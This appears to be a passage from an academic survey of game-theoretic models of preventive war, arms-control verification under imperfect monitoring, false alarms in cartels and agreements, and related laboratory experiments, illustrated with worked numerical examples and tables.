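B's programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, so A may watch for years and attack only near the end. This gives B a reason to hide its progress even if everyone knows it has a programme. Bas and Coe compare an A that sees everything, and can wait until the last moment to attack, with an A that sees nothing and has to estimate when B will finish. If the technology is difficult, that estimate will be spread over many years, so the risk may never look urgent in any one year. B may also get lucky and finish before A expects it to.

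### What silence tells the watching state

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, divided a nuclear programme into two stages, such as learning to enrich uranium and then building a working bomb. In each period, B has some chance of completing its current stage. A sometimes learns which stage B has reached and otherwise learns nothing. If B finishes the bomb, everyone finds out at once, for example because B tests it.

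Suppose A last knew for certain that B was in the first stage, and has heard nothing since. Let r be B's chance per period of reaching the last stage, and f its chance per period of finishing once it is there. (B can also do both in the same period, with probability r × f.) Bas and Coe show that, after i periods without news, A's belief that B has reached the last stage should be:

belief = r × S ÷ (1 + r × S)

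where S = a + a² + … + aⁱ and a = (1 − f) ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.10 and f = 0.05, a is about 1.056. After five periods, S is about 5.9, and the belief is 0.59 ÷ 1.59, or 37 percent.

Listing the possible outcomes gives the same answer. After five periods, there is a 59 percent chance that B is still in the first stage, a 35 percent chance that it is in the last stage and a 6 percent chance that it has finished. A would know if B had finished, so it can rule that out. The other two outcomes total 94 percent, so the chance that B is in the last stage is 35/94, or 37 percent.

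| Periods without news | r = 10%, f = 5% | r = 5%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 58% | 27% |
| 20 | 79% | 37% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 47% |

As time passes, B has probably made progress, but the absence of a bomb test suggests that it hasn't been in the last stage for long. If the last stage is slower than the first, programmes tend to stay there for a long time, and A eventually becomes almost sure that B has reached it. If the last stage is quicker, most programmes that reach it soon end in a test, so B may still be in the first stage even after a long period without one.

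### When silence leads to attack

To decide whether to attack, A needs to know the chance that B will finish in the next period. That chance is f if B is in the last stage, but only r × f if B is in the first.

With the costs of the earlier example, A attacks if that chance is above 2.1 percent. If each period is a year, r = 10 percent and f = 5 percent, the chance is 1.9 percent after four silent years and 2.2 percent after five. If A has no prospect of learning more, it attacks after five years, when it still thinks there is a 63 percent chance that B is in the first stage.

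Bas and Coe call an attack on a first-stage programme a "mistaken" preventive war. A is right that B is trying to build a bomb but wrong about how close B is. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the victim of a mistaken war was not arming at all. Both kinds of mistake are rational given what A knew at the time, so a government that later regrets such a war did not necessarily reason badly.

Suppose now that A loses 0.15 a year by going to war, which raises the threshold to 7 percent. A never attacks the same programme, even with proof that B is in the last stage, because B's chance of finishing in any year from that stage is only 5 percent.

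When r = 5 percent and f = 10 percent, A attacks if it learns that B is in the last stage, because a 10 percent chance of completion is above the threshold. If A hears nothing, its belief that B is in the last stage levels off near 47 percent. The chance of completion then never rises above 5 percent, so A keeps waiting indefinitely.

These examples leave out the value of waiting for news. A report that B is still in the first stage would return A's belief to zero and might spare A an unnecessary war. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) used a computer to solve an early version of the two-stage model, written with Bas. Better intelligence usually led A to wait longer, and the share of mistaken wars fell quickly. But when A's intelligence was poor to begin with, improving it could also let more programmes succeed, because B sometimes finished while A was waiting for a report.

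If B was expected to complete the first stage of its programme more quickly, it generally became less likely to get the bomb, because A attacked earlier. Bas and Coe similarly warn in their 2016 article that delaying a rival's programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation.

Chance has a large role in this model. Two identical programmes can have different outcomes because one makes a breakthrough early or because a spy happens to report at the right time. A crisis may build during a long period without news and end suddenly when A learns that B has made little progress. Coe suggested that luck of this kind might explain some of the variation between historical cases, which would make that variation hard to explain from the costs of war or the balance of power alone.

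### If the attacker does not know the speed

In these calculations, A doesn't know which stage B has reached, but it knows r and f exactly, as well as the costs of war and how much the weapon would change the balance of power. The calculations also assume that reports about B's stage are never wrong. Coe argued that allowing false reports would make mistaken wars more likely but would not change the basic pattern. The assumption that A knows the speed of the programme is harder to relax.

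If A has the speed wrong, the formula gives a precise but misleading answer. Suppose A thinks B has a 10 percent chance per period of reaching the last stage, when the true chance is 2 percent, and f is 5 percent. After ten silent periods, A's belief will be 58 percent, when the true speed would give 14 percent. A government that used the fastest plausible speed to be safe would be practicing worst-case planning, which means acting as if the rival had the most dangerous capability consistent with the evidence. It would attack earlier and be mistaken more often.

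A state may also hold back from attacking because it underestimates a rival's progress. Bas and Coe argue that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer to copy the bomb than they did. The Soviets first tested one in 1949.

A may instead be unsure of the programme's speed, in which case silence can be reassuring. Suppose a programme has only one stage, and A thinks it is equally likely to be fast, with a 20 percent chance of success each year, or slow, with a 2 percent chance. At first, A puts the chance of success in the coming year at 11 percent. A fast programme would probably have succeeded within a few years, so each quiet year makes a slow one more likely. A's estimate for the coming year falls to 7 percent after five quiet years and to 4 percent after ten.

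Silence is therefore alarming if A worries mainly about how far a programme of known speed has advanced, but reassuring if A worries mainly that the programme might be fast. Real governments face both problems at once. It is unclear which effect is generally stronger, and this probably depends on how much A already knows about the technology from its own experience.

In the two-stage model, B has private information about which stage it has reached, which A may not know. Neither side knows when B's next breakthrough will come. If A could always see B's stage, wars based on a wrong guess about it would disappear, but A would still attack when B was in the last stage and the risk of completion was too high. That war comes from a commitment problem, because B can't credibly promise not to use the weapon to demand more.

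B can't convince A that its progress is slow just by announcing it, because B could say the same if its progress were fast. Inspections that A trusts can provide evidence. Bas and Coe note that a state whose progress is slow may open its programme to prevent an attack, while one that is advancing quickly has reason to keep inspectors out for as long as it can.

### If neither side has the weapon yet

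The preventive attackers discussed so far were already ahead. Bas and Coe's 2012 model also covers the period before either state has the new weapon. Even then, when neither side has an advantage to protect, a state may attack early if it expects to lose the race. It may also attack early if it expects whichever state gets the weapon first to start a war to keep its monopoly, because it then has less future peace to lose by attacking.

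The danger at this stage depends on how lopsided the race looks. If both sides are equally likely to get the weapon first and would gain equally from it, the expected shift in power is zero, even though the actual shift may be very large. Bas and Coe argue that uncertainty about future technology makes war less likely here. If neither state can tell which technology will matter or whom it will favor, neither has much reason to expect its position to worsen.

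### Trading a programme for concessions

Every attack in the two-stage model happens because the states have no agreement to stop the programme. In a later study of such deals, Bas and Coe conclude that states can make one only if damaging conflict would occur without it. States are most likely to make a deal when the programme is rudimentary or when A thinks it is close to success.

A late deal has to give B more, but A can enforce it with the threat of immediate conflict, while an early deal may be backed only by sanctions. The prospect of a late deal can also prevent an early one. If B expects better terms once it is close to a bomb, it has a reason to refuse the early offer and continue its programme, even if it would be content never to finish.

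## Arms agreements when cheating may be missed

A deal to stop a weapons programme can break down if one side suspects that the programme has continued in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the expectation of cheating, a common explanation for why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, is incomplete. A government under suspicion could let inspectors in, so a full explanation has to include what stops it from doing so. Fearon similarly argued that ignorance was not enough to explain war.

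### A deal without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A watches state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of a disputed good or takes a costly action against it, such as attacking or building up its own arms. If B accepts the offer, it can secretly pay to arm. The attempt succeeds with some probability, and B then reveals its new weapons to gain bargaining power. If the attempt fails, A may detect it before the next period or miss the violation.

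In a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as A sees no sign of arming. If A detects an attempt, the two states go back to whatever they would have done without a deal, which may be war. When B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal of this kind is possible exactly when

d × [s + m × (1 − s)] × surplus ≥ d × s × gain − cost

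Here s is the chance per period that arming succeeds, and m is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. The discount factor, d, is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth now. The cost is what B pays for each attempt. The gain is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A detected a failed attempt. The surplus is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer B for complying.

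Suppose the good is worth 1 per period and the discount factor d is 0.95, so having all of it forever is worth 20. Conflict would leave A with 13 and B with 4, so the surplus from avoiding it is 3. If B were newly armed, conflict would leave it with 12, so its gain from arming is 8. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1.

If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, B's temptation to cheat is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.66. The reward it could lose is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. B is deterred only if its chance of losing the reward is at least 0.66 ÷ 2.85, or about 23 percent. Ten of those percentage points come from B's success, because A stops giving the reward once B is armed. The other 13 points must come from A detecting failed attempts. Since 90 percent of attempts fail, A must detect about 15 percent of the failed ones.

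The required chance of detection rises quickly if B can arm faster. This illustration holds the other terms fixed, though a state that can arm faster may also gain more or less from arming.

| Chance per period that arming succeeds | Detection chance A needs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 40% | Even 100% is not enough |

A doesn't need to be confident of catching a determined cheater. If B had a 10 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of detection on each attempt, and kept trying, it would have a 43 percent chance of finishing before A caught it. B complies because it values the reward more than this gamble.

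The requirement also depends on how much a deal would save the two states. If the surplus were 1 instead of 3, A would need to detect 66 percent of attempts instead of 15, the same increase that tripling B's speed would cause. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers show little interest in arms control partly because their leaders don't think failing to agree would be very harmful. Leaders also worry that if they look eager for a deal, the other side will demand concessions in unrelated disputes. Arms control could therefore be rare even where monitoring is good.

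### Letting inspectors in

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors, permit surveillance flights or hand over records. Coe and Vaynman's central claim is that hidden arming therefore cannot prevent a deal by itself. They show that if inspections gave A no military advantage, some imperfect level of inspection would always make a deal possible. B would accept the inspections because it is better off with the deal.

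Inspections that prove compliance with an arms agreement may also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side in a conflict. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons, for example, could also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

Suppose inspections would raise the value of conflict to A from 13 to 15 and lower its value to B from 4 to 2. The chance that arming succeeds is again 10 percent. A deal is still possible, but the inspectors have to detect 22 percent of attempts to arm instead of 15. A now expects more from a conflict, so it will give up less of the good to reward B.

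If inspections raised the value of conflict for A to 16, no deal would be possible, however good the inspectors were at catching cheating. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 4.7 to it. A deal would therefore have to give the two states at least about 20.7 in total, but there is only 20 to share.

A commitment problem causes this kind of failure. A cannot promise to ignore what its inspectors learn, so B keeps them out and B's arming remains private information.

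The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases, because the work needs little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. The trade-off also depends on the country. Inspections expose less in a state where civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the armed forces.

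Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that without a deal, B stays closed to protect its chances in a conflict, even though A already knows that it is arming. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war for a similar reason, and that the trade-off also limited arms control between the world wars and during the Cold War.

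The appendix also covers the case where both states can arm. The same surplus then has to reward both. If each were as tempted as B in the original example, and neither admitted inspectors, each would have to detect 40 percent of the other's attempts to arm instead of 15 percent. If inspections are allowed, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

States may be able to reduce the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether B is complying, though B would have to trust that A's spies had not infiltrated it. Better satellites can also make inspectors unnecessary.

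### If no inspection is good enough

Coe and Vaynman's claim assumes that good enough inspections exist and that the two states can afford them. If inspections cost 0.05 per period, the total over all future periods is 1, which cuts the surplus from 3 to 2 and raises the required chance of detection from 15 to 27 percent. At 0.15 per period, inspections would use up the whole surplus, and the states would make no deal even if inspections exposed no secrets. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could happen but suspect it is rare, because inspectors are cheap compared with weapons and wars.

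Inspections might also be affordable but detect too few attempts to arm. If arming succeeds with probability 0.3 and the best inspectors would detect half of all attempts, no deal is possible, because A needs 66 percent to be detected. Hidden arming would then be enough to explain the failure, without any trade-off.

Scholars dispute whether this happens in practice. Debs and Monteiro thought that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, watching every possible site, could have satisfied the United States. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, are more doubtful about disclosure in general. A state that discloses information may still be hiding something, so the other side may be left wondering how much it has been allowed to see.

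Even perfect inspection can't support a deal if B can arm too quickly. In the example, no deal is possible once B's chance of success exceeds about 39 percent per period, because A can't respond until the next period and B too often has its weapons by then. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside by assuming that periods are short. They argue that perfect monitoring would support a deal even if A's response were slow, since A would respond just as slowly without a deal. But if A would otherwise have attacked before B could arm, waiting for evidence gives up that chance. Since A sees everything in this case, the deal fails because A has too little time to respond, rather than because of private information.

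Both states in the model know how fast B can arm. Suppose instead that B's chance of success per period is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent. If neither state knows which, B has to plan on the average of 20 percent, and a 37 percent chance of detection will deter it. If only B knows, and its chance is 30 percent, it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 66 percent. Inspections that detect half of all attempts would therefore deter B if neither state knew how fast it could arm, but not if B privately knew that its chance was 30 percent.

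Negotiators seldom have numbers like these. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, argues that they can't have much confidence in the probabilities they get from intelligence estimates, and that they fall back on simplifications such as worst-case thinking. In this example, if A assumed the worst case, it would insist on 66 percent whether or not B knows its own speed, and would reject some agreements that would have held.

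### Alarms when nobody has cheated

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may miss a violation but never wrongly accuses B. Real monitoring also produces false alarms, in which the monitoring side mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to leave their results broadly unchanged, but they add that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because B may be punished even if it complies.

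If the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent each month, the chance of five years without one is 0.98 to the 60th power, or about 30 percent. An agreement that ended for good at the first alarm would have about a 70 percent chance of collapsing within five years, even if everyone complied.

A can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but will miss more violations. Better technology reduces both errors, though it may not make an alarm easier to interpret. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill explains that a reliable system gives A more reason to trust an alarm but also more reason to think that B would not have dared to cheat.

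Suppose a poor monitoring system detects half of all violations and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when B complies. If B cheats 30 percent of the time, there is a 68 percent chance that B has cheated when the alarm sounds. A better system detects 90 percent of violations and gives false alarms only 2 percent of the time, which deters B from cheating in all but 2 percent of cases. After an alarm, the chance that B has cheated is now 48 percent, so A is less sure that B has cheated, even though both cheating and false alarms have become much rarer.

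Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found that states will use verification technology less often the better it is. In a simple inspection game, suppose B gains 1 by cheating unnoticed and loses 4 if A catches it. A 20 percent chance of getting caught is then enough to deter B. If each inspection detects half of violations, A has to inspect 40 percent of the time. If each detects 80 percent, A has to inspect only 25 percent of the time, so infrequent inspections can mean that the technology works well.

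More detailed evidence can encourage cheating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a defender that responds to every alarm until a new system sorts the alarms into probable and certain violations. The defender may then stop responding to the probable ones. Its opponent then has less to fear and cheats more often, until probable violations are again worthwhile to respond to.

### Punishment that ends

Economists have studied false alarms in cartels, where companies secretly agree to restrict output to keep prices high. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), each company sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price might mean that a company has cheated by producing too much, or that customers are buying less.

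The companies agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A company that cheats earns more at once but makes a return to competition more likely. If the companies have chosen the trigger price and the length of the competitive periods well, no company can expect to gain by cheating.

In equilibrium no company cheats, so every punishment is a response to a false alarm. The companies know this but punish anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without being punished, and they could no longer be confident that everyone had complied.

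In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, and the cartel breaks down about once a year for ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight companies in the 1880s. The repeated price wars may have held that cartel together, though an observer might have taken them as proof that it kept failing.

The same reasoning applies to an arms agreement that the parties suspend after an alarm. Suppose each month under the agreement is worth 1 to each party, a month of suspension is worth nothing, and cheating raises the monthly chance of an alarm from 2 to 20 percent. A party that complies can expect a suspension after about 50 months, and one that cheats after about 5. To deter cheating, the suspension has to be long enough that the loss from reaching it sooner outweighs the gain from cheating.

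| Extra gain from each month of cheating | Shortest suspension that deters it | Share of time the agreement is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months | 94% |
| 2 | 15 months | 77% |
| 4 | 40 months | 56% |
| 9 or more | No length is enough | None |

These figures do not discount future benefits. Short suspensions can preserve the agreement despite false alarms if the temptation to cheat is small, but when it is large, the parties have to spend much of their time punishing each other for violations that nobody committed.

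The parties to an arms agreement can make mistaken suspensions rarer by inspecting after each alarm and suspending the agreement only if the inspection confirms a violation. Suppose alarms occur in 20 percent of months with cheating and 2 percent of months without it, and inspections confirm 80 percent of real violations and 10 percent of false alarms. Requiring confirmation lowers the monthly chance of a mistaken suspension from 2 percent to 0.2 percent and raises the chance of five years without one from 30 to 89 percent. The chance that a month of cheating leads to a suspension falls only from 20 to 16 percent. This calculation assumes that inspectors rarely repeat the mistake that caused the alarm. If a harmless building looks suspicious from both the air and the ground, an inspection helps much less.

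Temporary punishment suits cartels because a company that overproduces earns a little extra each month and gains no lasting power over the others. But a state that cheats on an arms agreement may get a weapon that changes every later negotiation. If one successful violation is worth many years of cooperation to that state, a three-month suspension will not deter it. Special inspections take time, so they are useful only if they finish while other states can still respond.

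### When only one side sees the alarm

Every firm in Green and Porter's cartel sees the same price, so they all know when a punishment should begin and why, whereas the parties to an arms agreement often see different evidence.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these situations in a model where two states repeatedly choose between peaceful and hostile actions. Each state is either normal, and prefers peace if the other is peaceful, or aggressive, and is always hostile. Sometimes one state mistakes a peaceful action for a hostile one.

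Two normal states eventually settle into lasting peace if both can see when a false alarm has occurred. A state whose peaceful action caused the false alarm then knows why the other has turned hostile, and it can keep acting peacefully until the other sees its actions correctly.

If only one state sees the alarm, a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict. Suppose B wrongly concludes that A has been hostile, and retaliates. A doesn't know about the mistake, so it takes the retaliation as evidence that B is aggressive and becomes hostile too. B now thinks it was right. One mistake has such a lasting effect partly because the states in this model consider only the present period and ignore what they could gain by testing whether the other is willing to make peace.

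The threat of punishment is also weaker when only one state can see the evidence of cheating. In a bargaining model by Wolitzky that the two economists summarise, one state can deter the other from taking too much by promising to respond whenever the evidence crosses a fixed threshold. This works if both states can see the evidence, both care enough about the future, and very strong evidence is a reliable sign of a violation. If only the defending state sees the evidence, it is tempted not to respond, because it expects the alarm to be false. Its opponent can't observe the broken promise but can predict it, so the threat deters it less.

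This is an argument for monitoring that reports to all parties at once. Such monitoring may conflict with security, since sharing evidence can reveal how a government collected it.

States that restrain themselves without a formal agreement have no common record to consult. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated arms races in which states communicate mainly through what they build. A state with a reciprocal strategy copies its rival's last change, while a more cautious state matches only part of its rival's restraint. Suppose states A and B are each adding 10 missiles a year, and A cuts its additions to 6. B also adds 6 if it is reciprocal, or 8 if it is cautious.

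Small misperceptions can undo tacit bargaining. If each state overestimates the other's additions by 2, B sees 8 missiles when A adds 6, so B adds 8. A then sees 10 and returns to its old rate. Downs and Rocke included some bias in their simulation and noted that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

A state may also detect a real violation but wrongly assume that the other government ordered it. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson count problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. If a local commander breaks the rules without orders, for example, a harsh response punishes a government that meant to comply.

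### How a programme's progress affects a deal

As a weapons programme advances, cheating becomes more tempting, but the other side also becomes willing to do more to stop it. This helps to explain why Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), expect deals to be more likely early or late in a programme than in the middle.

Coe and Vaynman's formula illustrates the pattern. Suppose A detects 40 percent of attempts to arm. While B's programme is far from success, A would respond to cheating only with sanctions, so a deal that avoids a confrontation saves the two states just 1. Once B is close, A would go to war, so a deal saves them 3. The other terms are the same as before.

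| Stage of B's programme | Chance per period that arming succeeds | Reward B needs to comply | Most A can offer | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 0.7 | 1 | Yes |
| Middle | 10% | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| Late | 20% | 2.9 | 3 | Yes |

In the middle stage, B's programme is promising enough that B would give it up only for large concessions, but A isn't yet alarmed enough to make them. Further progress makes a deal possible again because both states would then fare worse without one. If progress made the programme more likely to succeed without making conflict more damaging, a deal would become impossible again.

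If B refuses an early deal and waits for a late one, it gives up 0.7 now for the chance of 2.9 and risks an attack before the two states reach an agreement.

The deal A can offer depends on how close it believes B is to success. B might therefore gain by exaggerating its progress to get a late-stage deal, or by hiding its progress to avoid an attack. Inspections that showed B's true stage would remove this uncertainty, but they could reveal that the programme is in the middle stage, where the states have no deal to make.

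Spaniel (2019) expects agreements to come sooner than Bas and Coe do. In his model, a state doesn't build nuclear weapons if they are too expensive or if it faces a credible threat of preventive war. Otherwise, its rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts them. A long negotiation over a half-finished programme is therefore easier to explain with Bas and Coe's theory than with Spaniel's.

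## Laboratory experiments on hidden strength and noisy cooperation

The bargaining models describe what governments would do if they reasoned correctly about what their rivals might be hiding. Researchers have tested similar games on people, mostly students, who play for money. An experimenter can change only one thing, such as whether players know each other's costs, so any difference in behavior probably comes from that change. The size of the effect is harder to apply to world politics, because a government that misjudges an opponent risks losing a war rather than a few dollars.

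### Hidden costs and broken promises

Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested private information and the commitment problem in the same game. Players acted as national leaders dividing a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents. Country A proposes a division, and country B accepts it or fights. A war at this stage gives each country 5 points minus its cost of fighting. If B accepts, the game moves to a second stage in which A is stronger, and a war would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus their costs.

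Players spent five rounds in which A had to keep its first proposal and five in which A could change it in the second stage. One group knew their opponents' cost of war, while the other knew only that it was a whole number from 0 to 4.

Suppose both players know that each side's cost is 2. Fighting in the first stage is worth 3 points to B. If A has to keep its first proposal, it can ask for 7 and B will accept the other 3, so in theory there is no war. If A can change its proposal, it will ask for 9 in the second stage, when fighting is worth only 1 to B, so in theory B always fights in the first stage.

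Quek found that fighting increased sharply when A could change its proposal, but that private information made no significant difference. This result is good evidence that people respond to commitment problems. It is much weaker evidence that private information is harmless, because everyone's cost of war was in fact 2 points. The payoffs in Quek's instructions give A these prospects when its proposal is binding and it doesn't know B's cost:

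| A's demand | Chance of war, as A sees it | A's average payoff | What a B with a cost of 2 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 | Accept |
| 6 | 20% | 5.4 | Accept |
| 7 | 40% | 5.4 | Accept |
| 8 | 60% | 5.0 | Fight |

A's best demands are 6 and 7, and the opponents A actually faced should have accepted either one. When A could change its proposal, B should have fought with or without private information. So theory gave little reason to expect private information to make a difference in either case. The private information was also about the cost of fighting. Under Fey and Ramsay's theorem, this is less dangerous than private information about strength.

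Quek argued that the small stakes may understate the commitment problem, since people might trust each other less when lives depend on it. That is plausible, but leaders might also be more reluctant to fight when war kills people.

In a game by Carrillo and Palfrey, each player knows only their own strength and chooses to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets a payoff in between.

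In theory, everyone should fight, because a willingness to compromise is a sign of weakness. Similar reasoning kept Alice and Bob from betting on their dice, but their bet required both to agree, whereas here either player can force a fight. In the experiment, players often compromised anyway.

### What players learn from a challenge

Much of the theory depends on what a state concludes when its rival makes a threat or refuses a demand. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, asked 96 students directly what they concluded. Each player had a private value, zero on average, that was added to their payoff if there was a fight.

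The first player decided whether to challenge the second, who could concede or resist. If the second player resisted, the first had to fight or back down. Backing down cost 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others. After seeing what their opponent did, players estimated the opponent's private value and earned more money for accurate estimates.

When the penalty for backing down is 0.1, even a player who would never fight should make the challenge, because bluffing risks little. The second player should then learn nothing from the challenge. When the penalty is 0.3, only players who are prepared to fight should make a challenge.

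| What the opponent did | True average value (cost 0.3) | Average estimate (cost 0.3) | True average value (cost 0.1) | Average estimate (cost 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Conceded | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

Players took a challenge more seriously when backing down carried a larger penalty, as Fearon's account of costly signals implies. Even a challenge with a small penalty was informative, because some players with low values did not bluff when they should have. Tingley has also reported evidence from a deterrence experiment that costless verbal threats may matter, although most bargaining models treat them as empty.

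After the other three choices, players changed their estimates in the right direction but not by enough. About a third of those who saw an opponent concede still gave an estimate of exactly zero, as if they had learned nothing. Players who met resistance also underestimated their opponents' strength. This is a problem for the argument that a state whose demand is refused will realise its rival is strong and make a better offer. The state may still underestimate its rival and offer too little.

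However, a player's payoff from fighting depended only on their own value, so the first player had no use for an estimate of the second player's value. The second player could use an estimate of the first player's value to help predict whether the first would fight. Tingley and Wang found that beliefs fitted the theory best where they mattered for a choice. Governments have strong reasons to care about a rival's strength, so they may estimate it better than these students did.

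### Cooperation when players make mistakes

Other experiments more closely resemble an arms agreement that has to last. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections in later rounds.

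Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added mistakes to this game. Their 384 subjects gave up 2 points to cooperate, which gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the session. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another. In most sessions the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The other player saw the resulting move but not the intended one, so they couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

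At an error rate of 1 in 8, two players who always tried to cooperate would have a 12 percent chance of completing eight rounds without an apparent defection. The results below are for sessions in which cooperation was worth 8 points to the other player.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
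| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The lower error rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, because players became much more willing to overlook a first defection. Many told the experimenters that they had assumed it was an error. At the higher rate, cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points but did not collapse.

The gains from cooperation mattered at least as much as the errors. With errors in 1 of 8 choices, players cooperated about 60 percent of the time when cooperation gave the other player 5 or 8 points, 49 percent when it gave 4, and 32 percent when it gave 3. In the 3-point sessions, constant defection was the only equilibrium, so even 32 percent was more cooperation than theory predicts.

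Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how many points each would earn against that mix. The errors are again 1 in 8:

| Strategy | Points when cooperation gives 3 | Points when cooperation gives 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |
| Cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Copy the other player's last move | 2.4 | 29.0 |
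| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 29.7 |

The ranking of strategies reverses as cooperation becomes more valuable. Patience mostly gives the other player more chances to take advantage when cooperation is worth little, but at high values a player who never forgives loses a valuable partnership to the first mistake. Two players who copy each other do better than players who never forgive, though one error can set off a long exchange of retaliation.

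Even in the 8-point sessions, an estimated 23 percent of players always defected, and they earned almost 30 percent less than the most patient strategy in the table would have. Some of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it would earn them more. A government that relies on worst-case planning could have the same problem, since it never finds out whether its rival would have kept an agreement.

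Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the result in 2016, according to FORRT, which catalogues replications. But the result favors patience partly because players risk little by being patient in this game. A player who cooperates once more after a defection risks 2 points, while restored cooperation earns each player 6 points a round. In an arms agreement, overlooking a violation may give the other side time to finish a weapon. The experiment is therefore a better guide to small or ambiguous violations than to a rapid breakout.

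### When each player sees different evidence

In that experiment, both players saw the same moves. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also tested what happens when they don't. In one version of their game, players saw each other's choices perfectly. In another, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time, and both players saw both signals. In a third, each player saw only the signal about the other. The 2015 working paper gives these results for 206 subjects in New York, whose games lasted about ten rounds on average:

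| | Perfect information | Shared noisy signals | Private noisy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Players who always defected (estimate) | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Players with a strategy that tolerated some bad signals (estimate) | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Noise did not reduce cooperation in this experiment, even when the signals were private. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, one false alarm that only one side sees can start a permanent conflict. The players in the experiment avoided this by reacting less to single signals. About a fifth of those with private signals kept something like a running tally and defected only when bad signals outnumbered good ones.

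The participants knew the exact error rate, and after each game they saw a full record of what both players had really done. They could therefore learn from experience how often an apparent defection was a false alarm. Governments usually have neither advantage, and one that suspects a rival of cheating may wait decades for the archives that would show whether it did.

Ten percent is also a modest amount of noise. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which players with private signals cooperated less when the signals were less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell steadily as a shared signal became noisier. The experiments suggest that people can cooperate despite occasional errors but do so less when errors are common. They don't give negotiators a usable threshold, because the effect of a given error rate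 varied with the payoffs and the kind of signal.

### Talking about what happened

None of these players could talk to each other. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) let some players talk and found that a conversation before the game led to very high cooperation at the start. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report in *Playing Against the Machine* that the gain was 53 percentage points under the most accurate form of monitoring. Talking before every round raised cooperation further, mainly because players could return to incomplete agreements.

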